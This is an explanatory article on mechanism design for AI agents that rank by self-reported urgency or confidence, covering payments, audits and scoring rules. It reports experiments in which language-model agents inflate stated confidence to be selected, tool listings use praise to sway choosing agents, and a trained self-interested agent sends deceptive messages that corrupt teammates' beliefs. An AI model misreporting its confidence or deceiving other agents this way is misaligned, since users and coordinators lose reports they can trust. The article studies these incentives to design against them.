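# Incentives to misreport state when default rules rank AI agents by their own claims

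## Why a rule that ranks agents by their own claims rewards exaggeration

A default rule is a standing rule that settles conflicts between agents without anyone judging the particular case. The agents may be people, companies, vehicles or computer programs. Many default rules give priority to whichever agent reports the greatest urgency, need, confidence or shortage. Such rules help decide which job a computing cluster runs next, which vehicle gets a green light and which patient is next in line for an organ. They are appealing because the agent that loses most by waiting ought to go first, and the agent itself usually knows best how much it would lose. But the agent also gains by going first, however much it would actually lose by waiting. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for agents with private information and their own aims, has a small set of results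 on this problem, most of which take only a few lines of algebra.

### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two delivery robots owned by different contractors reach a narrow hospital doorway at the same moment. One carries clean linen, and the other carries blood samples to the laboratory. On a scale from 0 to 10, the linen robot loses 3 if it has to wait, and the lab robot loses 5. These losses are the robots' private state, meaning facts about an agent that the door's controller cannot observe directly. The controller receives only a report from each robot, which is a number the robot sends about its own private state. Under the default rule, the robot with the higher report goes first, and a coin toss breaks ties. A misreport is a report that differs from the private state, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

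If both robots report truthfully, the lab robot goes first and avoids a loss of 5, while the linen robot loses 3. The opposite order would avoid a loss of only 3.

Each robot has a reason to exaggerate, though. If the lab robot reports 5, the linen robot does better by reporting 6. The lab robot then does better by reporting 7, and so on up to 10. Neither robot needs to guess the other's report, because a report of 10 always wins or ties, and no lower report ever does better. Both therefore report 10, and a coin flip decides between them. The door saves 3 half the time and 5 half the time, for an average of 4. Compared with truthful reporting, the linen robot is 1.5 better off and the lab robot is 2.5 worse off.

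The damage in this example is half the gap between the two true costs. Exaggeration therefore does little harm among agents with similar needs, because it hardly matters who goes first. It does far more harm when one agent has a real emergency and the rest have routine errands, which is the case an urgency-based rule is meant to handle.

Reports like these are cheap talk, meaning that agents face no direct penalty for what they send and nobody can check it. The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), has a well-informed sender pass a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. How much the message reveals depends on how closely their aims align. The sender can tell the whole truth if their aims coincide, but in effect reveals only a range containing the truth if their aims differ somewhat. If the sender wants the same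 action whatever the facts, as a robot at a door always wants to go first, no message conveys anything in equilibrium (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course). The theory also covers the case where a hospital owns both robots and programs each to keep their joint waiting losses low, so that neither has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable information, which an agent can withhold but cannot falsify, at the other.

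### Why no free rule can do better

In a cheap-talk model, the receiver hears the message and then does whatever suits the receiver best. The designer of a default rule instead fixes the response to every report in advance. Even so, one can briefly prove that no rule that ranks agents by their own claims can make them report truthfully, even if it uses brackets, lotteries or a discount on high claims.

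A rule is strategyproof if no agent can do better by misreporting than by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. If every agent is better off with the slot, and the rule involves no payments, checks or later consequences, then under any strategyproof rule an agent's chance of winning cannot depend on its own report.

To see why, hold the other agents' reports fixed and let w(r) be the agent's chance of winning when it reports r. An agent that would lose v by waiting, with v above zero, gains v × w(r) on average. Now take any two possible costs, v and v′. An agent whose true cost is v must not gain by reporting v′, so

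v × w(v) ≥ v × w(v′), and therefore w(v) ≥ w(v′).

An agent whose true cost is v′ must also not gain by reporting v, so w(v′) ≥ w(v) by the same step. The two chances are therefore equal. Since v and v′ could be any two costs, w is the same for every report.

The size of the stake cancels out of the inequality. An agent with a lot to lose and an agent with almost nothing to lose both prefer the highest chance available, so the rule cannot offer one of them anything that the other would not also take. This result is a special case of a theorem in Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, which bounds how much an agent's payment must change when its report changes its chance of winning. If payments are zero, the chance cannot change either. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) uses a weaker requirement,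 under which truth need only be the best policy on average over what the others might report. Without checks, this requirement still forces each agent's average chance of winning to be the same whatever it reports.

Under this constraint, neither robot's chance of going first can depend on its own report. If one of them always goes first, the two chances add up to one, so neither can depend on the other's report either. The rule therefore has to ignore both reports. It can toss a coin or use something the controller observes, such as which robot arrived first. It can also always put blood before linen, which is right here but would be wrong if the operating theatre had run out of sheets. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, write that reports in a single free allocation carry "virtually no information". At most they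 reveal whether an agent wants the resource at all.

A better-known theorem, due to Gibbard and Satterthwaite, covers choices among three or more outcomes when agents may rank those outcomes in any order. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule that can reach every outcome is a dictatorship, in which one agent's preference always decides. Payments offer a way around this result because they restrict the preferences agents can have. Everyone would rather pay less for the same outcome.

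The incentive to exaggerate also depends on how much there is to share. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) analyses a planner who divides a stock among agents according to the amounts they request. An inflated request gains little when the stock is very small, because the planner's best rule caps even the largest requests, and nothing when the stock is ample, because everyone gets their full demand. Agents gain most from exaggerating when the stock is between these extremes.

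### What a payment changes

The hospital could instead charge for going first, billing the contractors in the same units as the waiting costs. The robot that goes first would pay its critical value, the lowest report with which it would still have won. If the linen robot reports 3, the lab robot's critical value is 3. The lab robot goes first, pays 3 and has a net gain of 2.

Neither robot can gain by misreporting. If the lab robot reports 10 or 4, it still wins and pays 3. If it reports 2, it loses the door and the gain of 2. The linen robot gets nothing by reporting truthfully, but to win it would have to outbid 5 and pay 5 to avoid a loss of 3. The saving is back at 5, and the payment only moves value from a contractor to the hospital.

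This is William Vickrey's second-price auction. It works because a winner's own report determines whether it wins but not how much it pays. Nisan contrasts it with the more obvious scheme, in which winners pay what they bid. Under that scheme, a lab robot that truthfully reported a loss of 5 would pay 5 to avoid it and gain nothing. It would therefore understate its loss instead of exaggerating it, lowering its report towards 3, and could lose the door if it guessed wrongly about its rival.

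Charging the critical value works only if the rule is also monotone, meaning that a winning agent would still win if it reported a higher value (University of Edinburgh lecture, 2026). A designer worried about exaggeration could easily break this condition. Suppose the controller treats any report above 8 as a probable lie and sends that robot to the back without charging it. Suppose also that the other robot reports 5. A robot with a true cost of 7 that reports truthfully wins and pays at most 7, since otherwise it would prefer to lose. A robot with a true cost of 9 that reports truthfully gets nothing, but by reporting 7 it would win, pay the same price and come out at least 2 ahead. No choice of price fixes this, so the most urgent robots gain by understating their costs. Nisan proves that when losers pay nothing and each agent's private state is a single number, a rule is strategyproof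 if and only if it is monotone and winners pay their critical value.

The two conditions also apply to allocation rules produced by machine learning. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, trained a neural network to accept or reject tasks as they arrive, each with a reported value, duration and demand for resources. An ordinary network might learn to favour a middling value over a higher one, so they designed theirs to prevent this. Reporting a higher value can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, and reporting a longer duration or larger demand can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The price of an accepted task is the lowest value the network would have accepted for it. On a simulated stream of tasks for four resources, the network reached 97.8% of an upper bound on total value, compared with 89.0%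 for first-come, first-served. Part of that gap comes from the network holding back capacity for later tasks, but it gives some idea of how well a rule can allocate resources when reports are reliable.

With more agents, or several places to hand out, the critical value generalises to the pivot payment. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others, which is the best total they could have reached without it minus the total they get with it there, both computed from their reports.

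Suppose a third robot, carrying mail, also needs the doorway and loses 2 for each minute it waits. Each passage takes one minute, and the linen robot's 3 and the lab robot's 5 are also losses per minute. Truthful reports put the lab robot first, the linen robot second and the mail robot third. The lab robot delays each of the others by a minute, so it pays 3 + 2 = 5. The linen robot delays only the mail robot, so it pays 2. The mail robot delays neither of the others and pays nothing. The table shows each robot's waiting loss plus its payment for every place it could get by changing its report while the other two stay truthful.

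| Robot (loss per minute) | Going first | Going second | Going third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab (5) | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Linen (3) | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Mail (2) | 0 + 8 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Each robot does best with the place it gets by reporting truthfully. This holds in general because the payment makes an agent's own result equal to the whole group's total, minus an amount the agent cannot influence. The rule picks the order with the best total according to the reports, so a false report can only move the rule away from the order that is best for the agent. *Positional queuetions* (Yankovskiy, 2025) applies the same payment to auctions for places in a queue where some participants take longer to serve than others. The efficient order then ranks participants by waiting cost divided by service time, because a slow participant holds up everyone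 behind it.

### Where payments fail

The most common obstacle to using payments is that the agents have no money, or that nobody wants them to use it. Blanchard and Jaillet's examples are school places, scientific equipment, food for food banks and computing time inside a single organisation. Ben-Porath and colleagues add a more fundamental reason. The amount an agent would pay measures how much the slot is worth to that agent, but the rule's designer may care about something else. A government choosing a town for a new hospital wants to put it where it will do the most good, and if part of the aim is to serve the poor, asking towns to pay for it defeats the purpose. Robots fit the theory better than towns do, and researchers have proposed payments for robots that plan paths around one another.

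When the same agents meet repeatedly, future turns can partly replace money. The designer might give each agent a limited supply of points, so that a robot that claims an emergency today has fewer left for tomorrow. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that, over T rounds, the best such scheme falls short of a fully informed planner by at most an amount of order 1/√T per round, and by at most roughly 1/T under favourable conditions. The scheme does best when agents often have nearly equal needs, because the planner can then reward or penalise one of them with little loss to the group.

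Audits, meaning later checks of some reports against the facts, are another substitute. Ben-Porath and colleagues study how to allocate a single good among several agents who all want it, when checking a claim is costly but always reveals the truth. Checking the highest claim every time would remove the incentive to exaggerate, since a false claim would win nothing, but it wastes effort when even the highest claim is too small to be worth verifying. Under their optimal rule, the designer chooses a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If no other agent's claim, net of the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good without a check. Otherwise the designer checks the highest net claim and gives that agent the good only if the claim is true.

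Strategyproofness protects a rule against misreporting by a single agent, but not against collusion. The linen robot's report alone determines the lab robot's charge of 3, so two contractors who collude can lower that charge by having the linen robot report less.

The guarantee also does not cover gains that the rule ignores. Suppose a client pays the linen contractor a bonus worth 4 whenever its robot goes first. Going first is now worth 7 to that robot, so it reports 7, wins, pays 5 and comes out 2 ahead. The rule still picks the robot that values the door most, but that robot is no longer the most urgent one, so the door saves 3 instead of 5. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the pivot payment to teams of AI agents and states this limit for its own scheme. The payment cancels only the benefits of selection that the platform controls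 and has modelled accurately, and even a small leftover benefit can make misreporting worthwhile for an agent close to the cutoff.

### False statements, wasted effort and outsiders

The wrong agent can end up at the front for three reasons, which need different remedies. The doorway example has so far covered only false reports, with the linen robot losing 3 by waiting but reporting 10. A payment can remove the motive to misreport, and an audit can reveal that the report doesn't match the facts.

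An agent can also gain priority by changing its actual state. Suppose the robot with the least battery charge goes through the door first, and the controller can measure the charge directly. A contractor then does better by charging its robots less, or by letting them idle with the motors running. The reading is accurate, so an audit finds nothing wrong and there is no misreport by the definition above. But the ranking no longer tracks need, and the contractor has wasted resources to get priority. Economists call a related idea "money burning", in which agents show how much they want something by giving up value that nobody else receives. Such waste sometimes helps to identify the urgent cases, so a designer has to weigh the better ordering against the resources lost.

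The last case is a false signal from an outsider. Someone with no robot in the corridor sends a message in the name of a robot that is there, or of one that doesn't exist. The proofs above assume that each report comes from the agent it describes and that this agent bears the consequences. An outsider neither pays nor waits, so prices don't deter them from sending false reports. The controller needs a way to tell where a message came from.

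### Why intention does not matter

A learned agent, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training or from adapting to feedback instead of hand-written rules, can send inflated reports without the knowledge and intent that words like "exaggerate" and "lie" suggest. The linen robot might start out sending reports near its true cost of 3, with some random variation, while its training strengthens whatever behaviour gets it through doors sooner. Against a rival that reports 5, its usual 3 loses but an occasional 6 wins, so training makes the 6 more frequent. If the lab robot learns in the same way, its reports rise too, and both robots' reports can climb to 10 without either contractor asking for it or either robot having a plan to deceive.

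The same process can also reduce exaggeration. Under the critical-value payment, the linen robot's stray report of 6 gets it through the door, but at a price of 5 for a saving of 3. If the training signal includes the payment, that report becomes rarer. A robot scored only on its delivery times learns to exaggerate under the paid rule just as it does under the free one, because its owner is charged and the training signal doesn't include the charge.

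Some agents misreport without being trained on the rule. Zhou and colleagues only described the payoffs to language models, and the models raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were rewarded for being selected. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents that misreported their preferences under a manipulable matching rule got partners they liked better.

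## Language-model agents ranked by stated confidence

Teams of language-model agents often produce more answers than anyone can use. One common remedy is a coordinator program that collects a confidence score from each agent and passes on only the answers with the highest scores. Here, an agent's private state is its belief that its answer is right, and its report is the score it sends. Zhou and colleagues tested how agents report confidence when they know that selection brings a reward.

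### Six agents, two places

The test uses 200 web-search queries from *AgentWebBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a user's agent coordinates several content agents that each manage their own website. Six content agents compete over each query. Two run on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The coordinator keeps only the documents from the two agents that report the highest confidence.

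Each agent first picked its documents and stated how likely they were to be relevant. Zhou and colleagues froze these choices and estimates, along with the evidence behind them, and then asked the same model for a final confidence under three conditions. In the neutral condition they only repeated the question. In the selection condition they told the model that it would gain by finishing in the top two, and in the third condition they added a score for accuracy. Because the documents stayed the same, a higher figure cannot reflect a better answer. The neutral condition shows how much the figures change when a model is asked the same question twice.

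The selection condition raised stated confidence by an average of 0.218 relative to the neutral re-report (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Four of the six agents start outside the top two, and 95.8% of these agents reported a figure high enough to cross the cutoff, compared with none in the neutral condition. The coordinator therefore chooses mostly among inflated figures. The accuracy score cut the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that started outside the top two still crossed the cutoff.

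### Why an accuracy score fails at a cutoff

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the Brier score, which is strictly proper. An agent that reports r receives a score of 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if its documents are relevant and 0 if not.

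Suppose an agent believes its documents have a 60% chance of being relevant. If it reports 0.6, its expected score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.75. For any belief and any report, the expected loss is the square of the difference between them, which here is 0.1² = 0.01.

This works as long as the score is all the agent cares about. At a cutoff, though, the agent also gains something by getting in, and it gains the whole amount at once. Call that benefit b, the size of the exaggeration d and the weight on the score η. An exaggeration that carries the agent over the line pays whenever

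b > ηd².

Suppose the cutoff is 0.65, a place is worth 0.05, and the penalty for misreporting is a weight η times the squared gap between report and belief. With a weight of 1, an agent with a belief of 0.60 can get in by reporting 0.66, for a penalty of only 0.06² = 0.0036. If the coordinator raises the weight to 100, the penalty rises to 0.36 and the agent no longer gains by exaggerating. But an agent with a belief of 0.64 needs to add only 0.02, and its penalty of 0.04 is still less than the value of a place. In general, an agent gains by exaggerating if it can cross the cutoff by adding less than √(b/η), where b is the value of a place. Multiplying the weight by 100 shrinks this margin only tenfold, from 0.22 to 0.022, and no finite weight eliminates it.

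In the experiment, the zone covers the whole scale because Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit and the weight to 1. An agent that gives its documents a 5% chance would lose 0.81 by claiming 95% and gain 1 by getting in. An agent that calculated perfectly would therefore cross every time against the other agents' initial figures. The 51.6% mostly shows that models doing the arithmetic unaided passed up a profitable exaggeration about half the time, so it is a poor guide to how well accuracy scoring can work. A larger weight would have left fewer agents with anything to gain by exaggerating.

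A principal can allow for exaggeration by raising the confidence threshold for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a principal who lets an AI agent act only if it reports a high enough chance of success. In their running example, the principal wants to approve every action with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of the Brier score. The principal should set the threshold at 0.7, because an agent that believes its chance is 0.4 loses exactly 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by reporting 0.7. An agent at 0.41 would lose only 0.084, so it reports 0.7 and is approved, while an agent at 0.39 would lose 0.096 and does not exaggerate. The principal therefore approves the same actions as it would if it knew the agents' beliefs, but every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so the reports will mislead anyone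 who uses them for another purpose.

The method works only if the prize is smaller than the penalty for the largest possible lie, which in this example is 0.6² = 0.36. The prize of 1 in the web-search experiment is too large. The coordinator in that experiment also has no fixed cutoff to raise, because its cutoff depends on the other agents' reports.

### Cancelling the benefit

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a more general fix. In its example, a mayor must hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the ceremony to go there, so a proper score alone leaves the forecaster with a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The mayor therefore combines the score with a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains from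 the decision. The forecaster then does best by telling the truth, because only the score still depends on the report.

Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring when they apply it to AI agents. A selected agent pays a charge equal to the benefit of selection, and every agent earns a score for accuracy. Their own proposal, audited pivot scoring, keeps the charge and the accuracy score. It also gives a selected agent a credit if its documents prove relevant and requires it to make the pivot payment.

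In the table, an agent competes with one rival for one place. The agent's actual confidence is 0.60, the rival reports 0.65, and the benefit of selection and the weight on the score are both 1. All amounts are expected values.

| | Reports 0.60 and stays out | Reports 0.70 and gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy score | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| **Total with accuracy scoring alone** | **0.76** | **1.75** |
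| Charge that cancels the benefit | 0 | −1 |
| **Total with compensated scoring** | **0.76** | **0.75** |
| Credit for relevant documents | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pivot payment | 0 | −0.65 |
| **Total with audited pivot scoring** | **0.76** | **0.70** |

Both repairs make truthful reporting the better choice, but by different margins. The agent loses 0.01 by exaggerating under compensated scoring and 0.06 under audited pivot scoring. The additional 0.05 is what the coordinator loses by taking the weaker answer. The difference matters most close to the cutoff. If an agent trails its rival by 0.01 and exaggerates just enough to outrank it, it loses about 0.0001 under compensated scoring but about 0.01 under audited pivot scoring.

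Without the score, the pivot payment would not motivate an agent to report its exact belief. It gives the agent a reason to want the right selection, but any report that leads to that selection earns the same payment. In one case from the paper, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 and receive the same amount.

The coordinator also has to find out which documents were relevant. Checking all of them takes a lot of work, so under both repairs it audits a random sample and scales up the scores to compensate. At the default audit rate of 30%, an agent due a score of 0.75 receives 2.5 if it is audited and nothing otherwise, so its average score is still 0.75. The coordinator must fix the audit rate before it sees the reports, and the sample must include answers that it did not select. Otherwise, only selected answers could earn a score, and being selected would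 again bring a bonus. Unselected answers are easy enough to audit when they are documents that someone can read and judge, but it would be much harder to audit an agent that bid for a repair job and never got to do it.

### When agents can look up the payoffs

Few models could work out these sums unaided. In a second experiment on the same 200 queries, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that lists the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool does not mark the best report, and each agent still chooses which one to send. Each agent also sees its own initial confidence and the other agents' reports.

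| | Accuracy scoring alone | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that cross the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries where the selection matches the one from initial confidence | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports that earn the highest available payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

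With accuracy scoring alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it (75.3% against 51.6%). This is expected, since the list of payoffs shows them that exaggerating earns a higher payoff. The same models reported almost exactly their initial confidence once the payoffs favoured it. This is little evidence of honesty, because the models mostly picked the line with the highest payoff from a table, and the repairs changed which line that was.

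Compensated scoring, the simpler repair, kept reports closer to the initial figures than audited pivot scoring did, and it reproduced the intended selection 7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). Audited pivot scoring had a slightly lower Brier loss and somewhat fewer crossings.

Audited pivot scoring's wider margin should help agents that miscalculate, and it did in simulations. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the language models with a program that picks the best-paying report, both repairs worked perfectly. They then added random errors to the program's payoff estimates. Those errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring caught up only when they weighted the accuracy score about eight times as heavily, which also multiplies the variance that audits add to that score by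 64. Still, the actual models made more mistakes under audited pivot scoring, which is the more elaborate rule. On this evidence, a platform whose agents can look up their payoffs has little reason to prefer it.

The simulations also give some idea of how much exaggeration harms the user. Zhou and colleagues measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. The coordinator would score 0.453 by ranking the agents on their initial confidence. Payoff-maximising agents lowered the score to 0.274 when their payoff depended only on being selected, and to 0.328 when accuracy scoring was added. With audited pivot scoring, it was 0.452. In a second simulated task, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faults in a database and competed for two chances to pass their diagnosis on. The success rate was 62.7% with accuracy scoring and 90.7% with audited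 pivot scoring.

### Did the models respond to the incentive?

The models read a description of the payoffs but received none. The talk of winning a place might have acted as a cue about tone, prompting more confident language regardless of the payoffs. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised the stated confidence of three small models across eight tasks, while an added instruction to report the model's internal probabilities made no significant difference.

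Researchers also cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so Zhou and colleagues use its initial stated confidence as a stand-in. This measure is unsteady. In the neutral condition, with nothing at stake, the second answer differed from the first by 0.185 on average. These differences must largely reflect noise. The comparison with the neutral condition removes their average effect, but the individual distances from "true" belief in this experiment deserve little weight.

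*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) avoids both difficulties. Its agent has no rivals and faces a single user, who hears whether the agent's confidence is high or low and then either gives it the task for a fee or does the work herself. The researchers told the model, gpt-oss-120b, its true chance of success on each task, which was either 15% or 85%, so a mistaken belief could not explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%, and almost never understated its chances on the others.

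The game has two rounds, and an agent that fails in the first can lose the user's trust in the second. When Arghal and colleagues raised the weight on the first fee from 0.05 to 0.65, the rate of false claims rose by about 15 percentage points. Only the numbers in the prompt had changed, so tone cannot easily explain the rise. The rate also ranged from 56% to 86% depending on how the question was worded, and it was lowest when the model had to write out the payoffs of each report before choosing. The direction of the effect looks solid, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the wording.

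The pattern also appeared on real tasks, where the model had to judge its own chances. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when Arghal and colleagues simply asked, and by 0.192 inside the game. The reports also became less informative inside the game, where the model was only 0.139 more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, compared with 0.285 outside it. The researchers calculated that a user who took the reports from the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. She could recover less than a third of that loss by marking the reports down, even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerates.

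Reputation does not restore honesty either. Arghal and colleagues prove that their two-round game has no equilibrium in which the agent always reports truthfully. If the user fully trusted the agent's reports, she would attribute any failure to bad luck. The agent would then face no penalty for false claims, so it would start making them.

### What the repairs assume

Both repairs depend on the coordinator knowing what selection is worth to each agent. In simulation, a 5% error in that figure cut the share of correct selections from 100% to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. A platform can know the value of credits it hands out itself, but then it could also stop handing them out. It will have much more trouble estimating what an outside company gains when its agent wins traffic or customers.

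Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion and assume that agents care only about the current round. They fix the answers before the reports, so an agent cannot respond by making a weak answer look better. They do not require the payments to balance, so someone may have to fund the scheme.

Rare audits also make payments less predictable. When the coordinator audits only 10% of answers, the variance of payments is 15.4 times its full-audit level on the web queries and 30.1 times on the database faults. Even an agent that could predict its score exactly would have a one-in-ten chance of receiving ten times that score and would otherwise receive nothing. In just over half of the rounds, the coordinator audits none of the six agents.

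A risk-neutral agent cares only about its average payment, not about how much payments vary. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for risk-neutral agents need not be proper for risk-averse ones. An agent that dislikes uncertainty might distort its report to make its income steadier. Variable payments would probably also slow down an agent that learns from them, since it would need many rounds to notice a penalty of 0.01 when payments range from zero to several points.

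### Overconfidence without a reward

Removing the incentive to exaggerate would not make stated confidence a good basis for ranking. The mathematics model was already overconfident before the game began. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a common design in which the most confident agent speaks next. In the paper's main setting, agents stated 79% confidence on average and were right 52% of the time. Their confidence still helped tell right answers from wrong ones. In two settings with Gemma models, however, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing at random among the valid answers.

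Overconfidence doesn't change a ranking if every agent overstates its confidence by the same amount. But the ranking fails when the agents that are wrong are also the most confident. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) derives essentially this condition for routing by confidence, which works if more confident agents have a lower risk of error and can otherwise do worse than a fixed combination of all the agents.

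Better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking. When Zhou and colleagues let their agents discuss and revise their initial beliefs, the Brier loss improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but search quality fell from 0.453 to 0.364. The revised beliefs were closer to the truth on average but distinguished the best agents from the rest less well. Self-assessments may still be useful, since *MarketBench* (2026) argues that they can improve task allocation if they contain even modest new information.

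### Agents and tools that describe themselves

An agent's report can also be text, such as the listings developers publish in public registries, which other agents read to decide which tools and agents to use. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the main protocols for these listings have a place for what a tool does and how to call it, but none for how often its results are correct. A reliable provider and one that overclaims can therefore publish the same advertisement. Mittal compares this to George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw. Similarly, a provider that spends money on reliability gets no more work for it, and may stop spending.

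Mittal's argument is theoretical, but experiments confirm that a listing's wording affects which tools agents choose. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it up to ten times as much. Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested praise separately from factual content. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of tools whose listings differed in one respect. Adding several kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Adding a verifiable specification raised it no more than adding a single superlative did.

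The models never chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise its listing contained. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised the nano model's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and the mini model's from 0% to 21%. Position had an even larger effect than praise when the listings were identical, with the first tool ahead by about 72 points.

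Audits are of little use against this kind of praise, because "world-class" states no fact that a later check could contradict and so is not clearly a misreport. Wang's results support changing what the choosing agent reads. The nano model picked the capable tool 88% of the time when the registry showed limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, up from 49% when it read ordinary prose with praise. It already reached 84% with prose that had no praise, so most of the improvement came from weakening the effect of the praise. Warning the models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

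For claims that do state a fact, Mittal proposes something close to an audit. Providers would publish a success rate and the test behind it, callers would occasionally set tasks whose answers they already know, and a record of past results would follow each agent. Honest listings become the better choice when keeping up a false claim under these checks costs a provider more than the claim brings in. A provider can still pass the tests and then swap in a cheaper model. Mittal's scheme discards old evidence when the model version changes, but the provider reports the version, so the scheme also puts an expiry date on every claim and has callers keep comparing the claim with the results they get.

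## Experiments in which learning agents send false reports

The web-search agents in the previous section inflated their confidence after researchers told them what a place in the top two was worth. Agents might also start sending false reports when nobody mentions the possibility, because training or feedback favours such reports. A rule that makes truthful reporting the best strategy helps only if agents follow that strategy, which the theory assumes they do.

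In these experiments, a false report may be a mistake rather than a strategy. A count of false statements doesn't distinguish an agent that forgets a payment from one that invents a payment, but changing the payoffs reduces false reports only if the agent responds to payoffs. The best way to tell strategy from error is to remove the gain from false reports and see whether they stop. Researchers who can't do that can check whether the false reports tend to favour the sender, or read any reasoning the model wrote before reporting.

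### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) trained teams of simulated robots to work together on a grid, then replaced one member of each team with an agent that pursued only its own reward.

Each agent sees only its surroundings. A neural network turns what the agent sees into a message, a list of numbers, which the agent sends to others within range. The agent then combines the messages it receives with its own view and picks a move. No human assigns a meaning to the numbers. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, shapes the messages and the moves together.

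In the first stage, the whole team learned to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, so agents gained by sending useful messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team, added the self-interested agent and trained only this newcomer. The training gave the newcomer credit for its teammates' moves as well as its own. If a message made a teammate turn away and the newcomer earned more as a result, the newcomer became more likely to send similar messages. The training did not reward falsehood as such. The frozen teammates acted much like a default rule, since they responded to every message in a fixed way and could not judge whether it was true.

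The agents faced three tasks. In the first, six agents spread out over a grid with obstacles, and an agent earned a point whenever it entered a cell that no agent had visited. The second was the same except that only cells in the right half counted, and the agents had to get there through a single gap. In the third, 16 agents moved through a warehouse-like layout, and each earned a point for every time step it spent at its own goal. No two agents could occupy the same cell, so they competed for space on the way. The table gives the average reward per agent.

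| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| **Newcomer cannot send messages** | | | |
| Newcomer | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Teammates | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| **Newcomer can send messages** | | | |
| Newcomer | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Teammates | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| **After the teammates retrain** | | | |
| Newcomer | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
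| Teammates | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the newcomer's reward by 128% in the first task, 229% in the second and 112% in the third. The messages also caused most of the harm to the team. A self-interested agent that could not send messages did its teammates fairly little harm, and almost none in path planning.

To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had seen from the message it sent. When they gave this network the newcomer's messages, the reconstructed maps and goals did not match the newcomer's real ones, while those of the cooperative agents did. The mismatch alone might only mean that the newcomer used a different code. But the researchers also decoded the teammates' picture of which cells the team had already covered, and it became wrong once the newcomer's messages reached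 them. An agent that wrongly believes a cell is covered has no reason to go there, which leaves the point for another agent.

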